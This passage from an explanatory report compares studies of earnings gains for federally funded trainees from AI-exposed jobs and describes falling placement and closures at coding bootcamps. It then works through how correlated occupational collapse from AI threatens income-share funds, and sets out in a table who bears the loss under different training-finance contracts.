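|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2012–2023 | 2012–2024 |
| Gain for trainees from exposed jobs | $1,470 a quarter on average | About $1,000 before 2020, $3,000 in 2022–2024 |
| Compared with trainees from less exposed jobs | About 25 percent lower | Lower at first, then rose sharply |
| Training toward AI-intensive work | $1,039 a quarter, a 29 percent penalty | No penalty stated in the abstract |
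| Main explanation for the recent gains | Employers were short of workers | Trainees moved into less exposed occupations |

Hyman and colleagues estimated the rise at $900 to $2,900 a quarter in an intermediate version of their paper, so the upward trend does not depend on the latest revision.

The penalty in the first version applied to people who trained for occupations highly exposed to AI. They still gained from training, but 29 percent less than the average trainee from an exposed job. The latest version gives a more positive assessment of such courses and attributes a small part of the recent gains to programs that teach skills for working alongside AI. In both versions, workers generally did better by moving away from exposed work.

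Whether a lender can expect later trainees to make similar gains depends on why recent trainees gained. If they gained because they chose safer occupations, later trainees could do the same. If they gained because employers in 2022 and 2023 were very short of staff, the result may not hold in a year like 2026, when hiring has stalled. Both could be true, since a worker can switch to a safer occupation more easily when it has many vacancies.

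The sample may also differ from the people AI displaces next. Many of the trainees from highly exposed jobs had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). A gain for a former cashier does not show what a course would do for a lawyer or financial analyst.

### Whether people moved to safer work

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Julian Jacobs and Jordan Canedy reached a less hopeful conclusion from records of 23 million periods of participation in the same federal program between 2017 and 2023. Among participants whose records were complete enough to compare jobs, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

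The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received training, while Hyman and colleagues studied people who did. Among Jacobs and Canedy's trainees, 39 percent moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29 percent to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with about 22 percent of participants who did not train. Jacobs and Canedy did not treat this gap as an effect of training, because trainees differ from other participants.

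They also measured exposure to the automation of the 2010s rather than to AI, because their index rates jobs by how routine the work is. A bookkeeper who becomes a copywriter moves to less routine work but may be just as exposed to AI. Only about 1 percent of records had enough information to calculate the full index, and those probably came from places with better-run programs.

It is hard to pick a new occupation that is safe from automation. Heavy truck driving was the most common new occupation among trainees, at 16 percent, followed by registered nursing at 5 percent. Several companies are now developing self-driving trucks. A five-month course in truck driving could pay off before those trucks become common, but someone who plans to drive for 20 years, or to repay a loan over ten, takes a bigger risk.

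### Coding bootcamps

Coding bootcamps, which teach programming in a few months, are an early test of what happens when AI changes the job that people are training for. Programming was attractive ten years ago because it paid well and did not require a degree. Many schools, including BloomTech, financed their courses with income-share agreements. Since then, AI has become good at writing the simple code that employers used to assign to beginners.

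Placement rates fell sharply at some coding bootcamps. At Launch Academy in Boston, the share of graduates who found jobs dropped from 90 percent to below 60 percent, and the school suspended its courses in May 2024, according to Slashdot's *Tech Job Slump Hits Coding Bootcamp Graduates as AI Reshapes Industry*. Vacancies for entry-level technology jobs had fallen by 67 percent.

Another school, Codesmith, reportedly did worse. The Reddit user michaelnovati wrote in *Full Archive* that its placement rate fell from 70 to 29 percent for 2023 graduates and that enrollment dropped by more than half. These figures come from a critic's posts and deserve less weight than audited ones. But the same user put placement at Launch School, a much smaller program, at about 70 percent within six months.

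Momentum, a bootcamp in North Carolina, closed in 2024 after placing 400 graduates at 120 companies. Its co-founder blamed weak demand and AI's effect on entry-level coding jobs (Axios, *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI*, 2024). Butrymowicz's *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt* (October 2026) describes a cybersecurity program that had the support of respected colleges and then shut down abruptly. Even colleges that could train people in something else face weaker demand. College enrollment in computer science is falling (ABC News, *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science*, 2026).

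AI is not the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily early in the pandemic and then laid off many people, so bootcamp graduates had to compete with experienced programmers. The schools also had problems long before ChatGPT. Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017) counted at least eight that had closed or announced they would close that year. Nobody has separated the effect of AI from these other causes.

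The cause of a low placement rate makes little difference to the size of a funder's loss. Suppose a fund signs income-share agreements with 100 students, paying $10,000 for each, before it knows how many will find programming jobs. Each graduate who finds one eventually pays the fund $13,000, and the others pay nothing. The fund advances $1 million and collects $1.17 million if 90 percent find jobs, $780,000 if 60 percent do, and $377,000 if 29 percent do.

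### When many agreements fail together

A fund can cope with some trainees failing to pay if their failures are unrelated. Suppose it now signs 1,000 of these $10,000 agreements, and each trainee has an 80 percent chance of paying $13,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The fund expects 800 people to pay a total of $10.4 million. Illness, moves abroad and dislike of the work largely average out across the trainees, so the number who pay will almost always be between 775 and 825, and the chance that the fund loses money is less than 1 percent.

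Now suppose all 1,000 trained as programmers, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI eliminates most entry-level programming jobs. If that happens, only 20 percent of them pay; otherwise, about 87 percent do. Each trainee still has an 80 percent chance of paying, and the fund's expected collections are still $10.4 million. But the fund now has a 10 percent chance of collecting only $2.6 million and losing $7.4 million.

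Signing more programmers would not help. If *p* is each trainee's chance of paying and *n* is the number of agreements, the standard deviation of the share who pay, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*] )

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two trainees' results. It is zero if they are unrelated and one if everyone pays or fails together. In the programming example, it is 0.25.

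| Number of agreements | Standard deviation if failures are unrelated | Standard deviation if *ρ* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 percentage points | 20.3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

As the fund grows, the (1 − *ρ*)/*n* term shrinks toward zero, but *ρ* stays the same. A fund with 10,000 programmers is therefore about as risky, relative to its size, as one with 100.

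Spreading the money across occupations helps. Suppose the fund trains 200 people in each of five occupations, and each occupation has an independent 10 percent chance of collapse. If one collapses, the fund still collects about $9.5 million and loses less than $500,000. Two or more would collapse about 8 percent of the time, and all five would collapse once in 100,000 times.

This protection depends on the five risks being independent, which is doubtful with AI. A single model can write code, answer customers and draft contracts, so an improvement to it could affect all three occupations. A recession could also hit them together, particularly if companies wait for one before they automate. For a fund that trains programmers, nursing and electrical work would probably be safer additions than customer service. But the fund could train only as many nurses and electricians as employers wanted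 to hire.

Funds have not always spread their risks, and many for-profit programs taught only programming. Nursing looks safer from AI, but funds that concentrate on it also depend on demand for one kind of worker.

TAA participants also faced shared risks, since a plant closure could weaken a whole town's economy. But the government paid for their courses, so a bad local job market did not leave them with training debt or bankrupt a training fund.

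### Who bears the loss

The contract determines who pays when an occupation collapses. The table continues the example of 1,000 programmers who each took a $10,000 course. Of these, 800 now earn less than the income threshold. For simplicity, the income-contingent loan charges no interest.

| Contract | What happens to payments | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training loan | All 1,000 trainees still owe the full amount with interest | Trainees, and the lender when they default |
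| Income-contingent loan | The 800 stop paying but still owe $8 million | The lender, for whatever it never collects, or taxpayers if the government made the loans |
| Income-share agreement | The 800 owe nothing while their income is low | The investor or fund, which loses up to $7.4 million |
| Shared debt, as at Yale | The 200 who still earn enough keep paying toward everyone's debt | Successful classmates, unless someone bails them out |
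| Repayment by an employer | Payments stop when the employer lays the trainee off | The trainee, if the contract says so, or the fund |
| Grant | Nobody owes anything | Taxpayers or donors, who have already paid |

The loss can also change over time. If some of the 800 retrain as electricians and earn more than the threshold, payments on the first agreement can resume. Someone with two agreements at 9 percent each and a salary of $50,000 would owe $9,000 a year if both applied to all earnings. The protection against low income would end just as the worker began to recover, leaving less for rent and savings than after a single successful course.

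A fund that relies on repayments also has less to lend when more people need it. With $2.6 million left of its original $10 million, it could finance courses for 260 people. The 800 programmers who need another occupation would compete for those places with everyone else the same technology had displaced.
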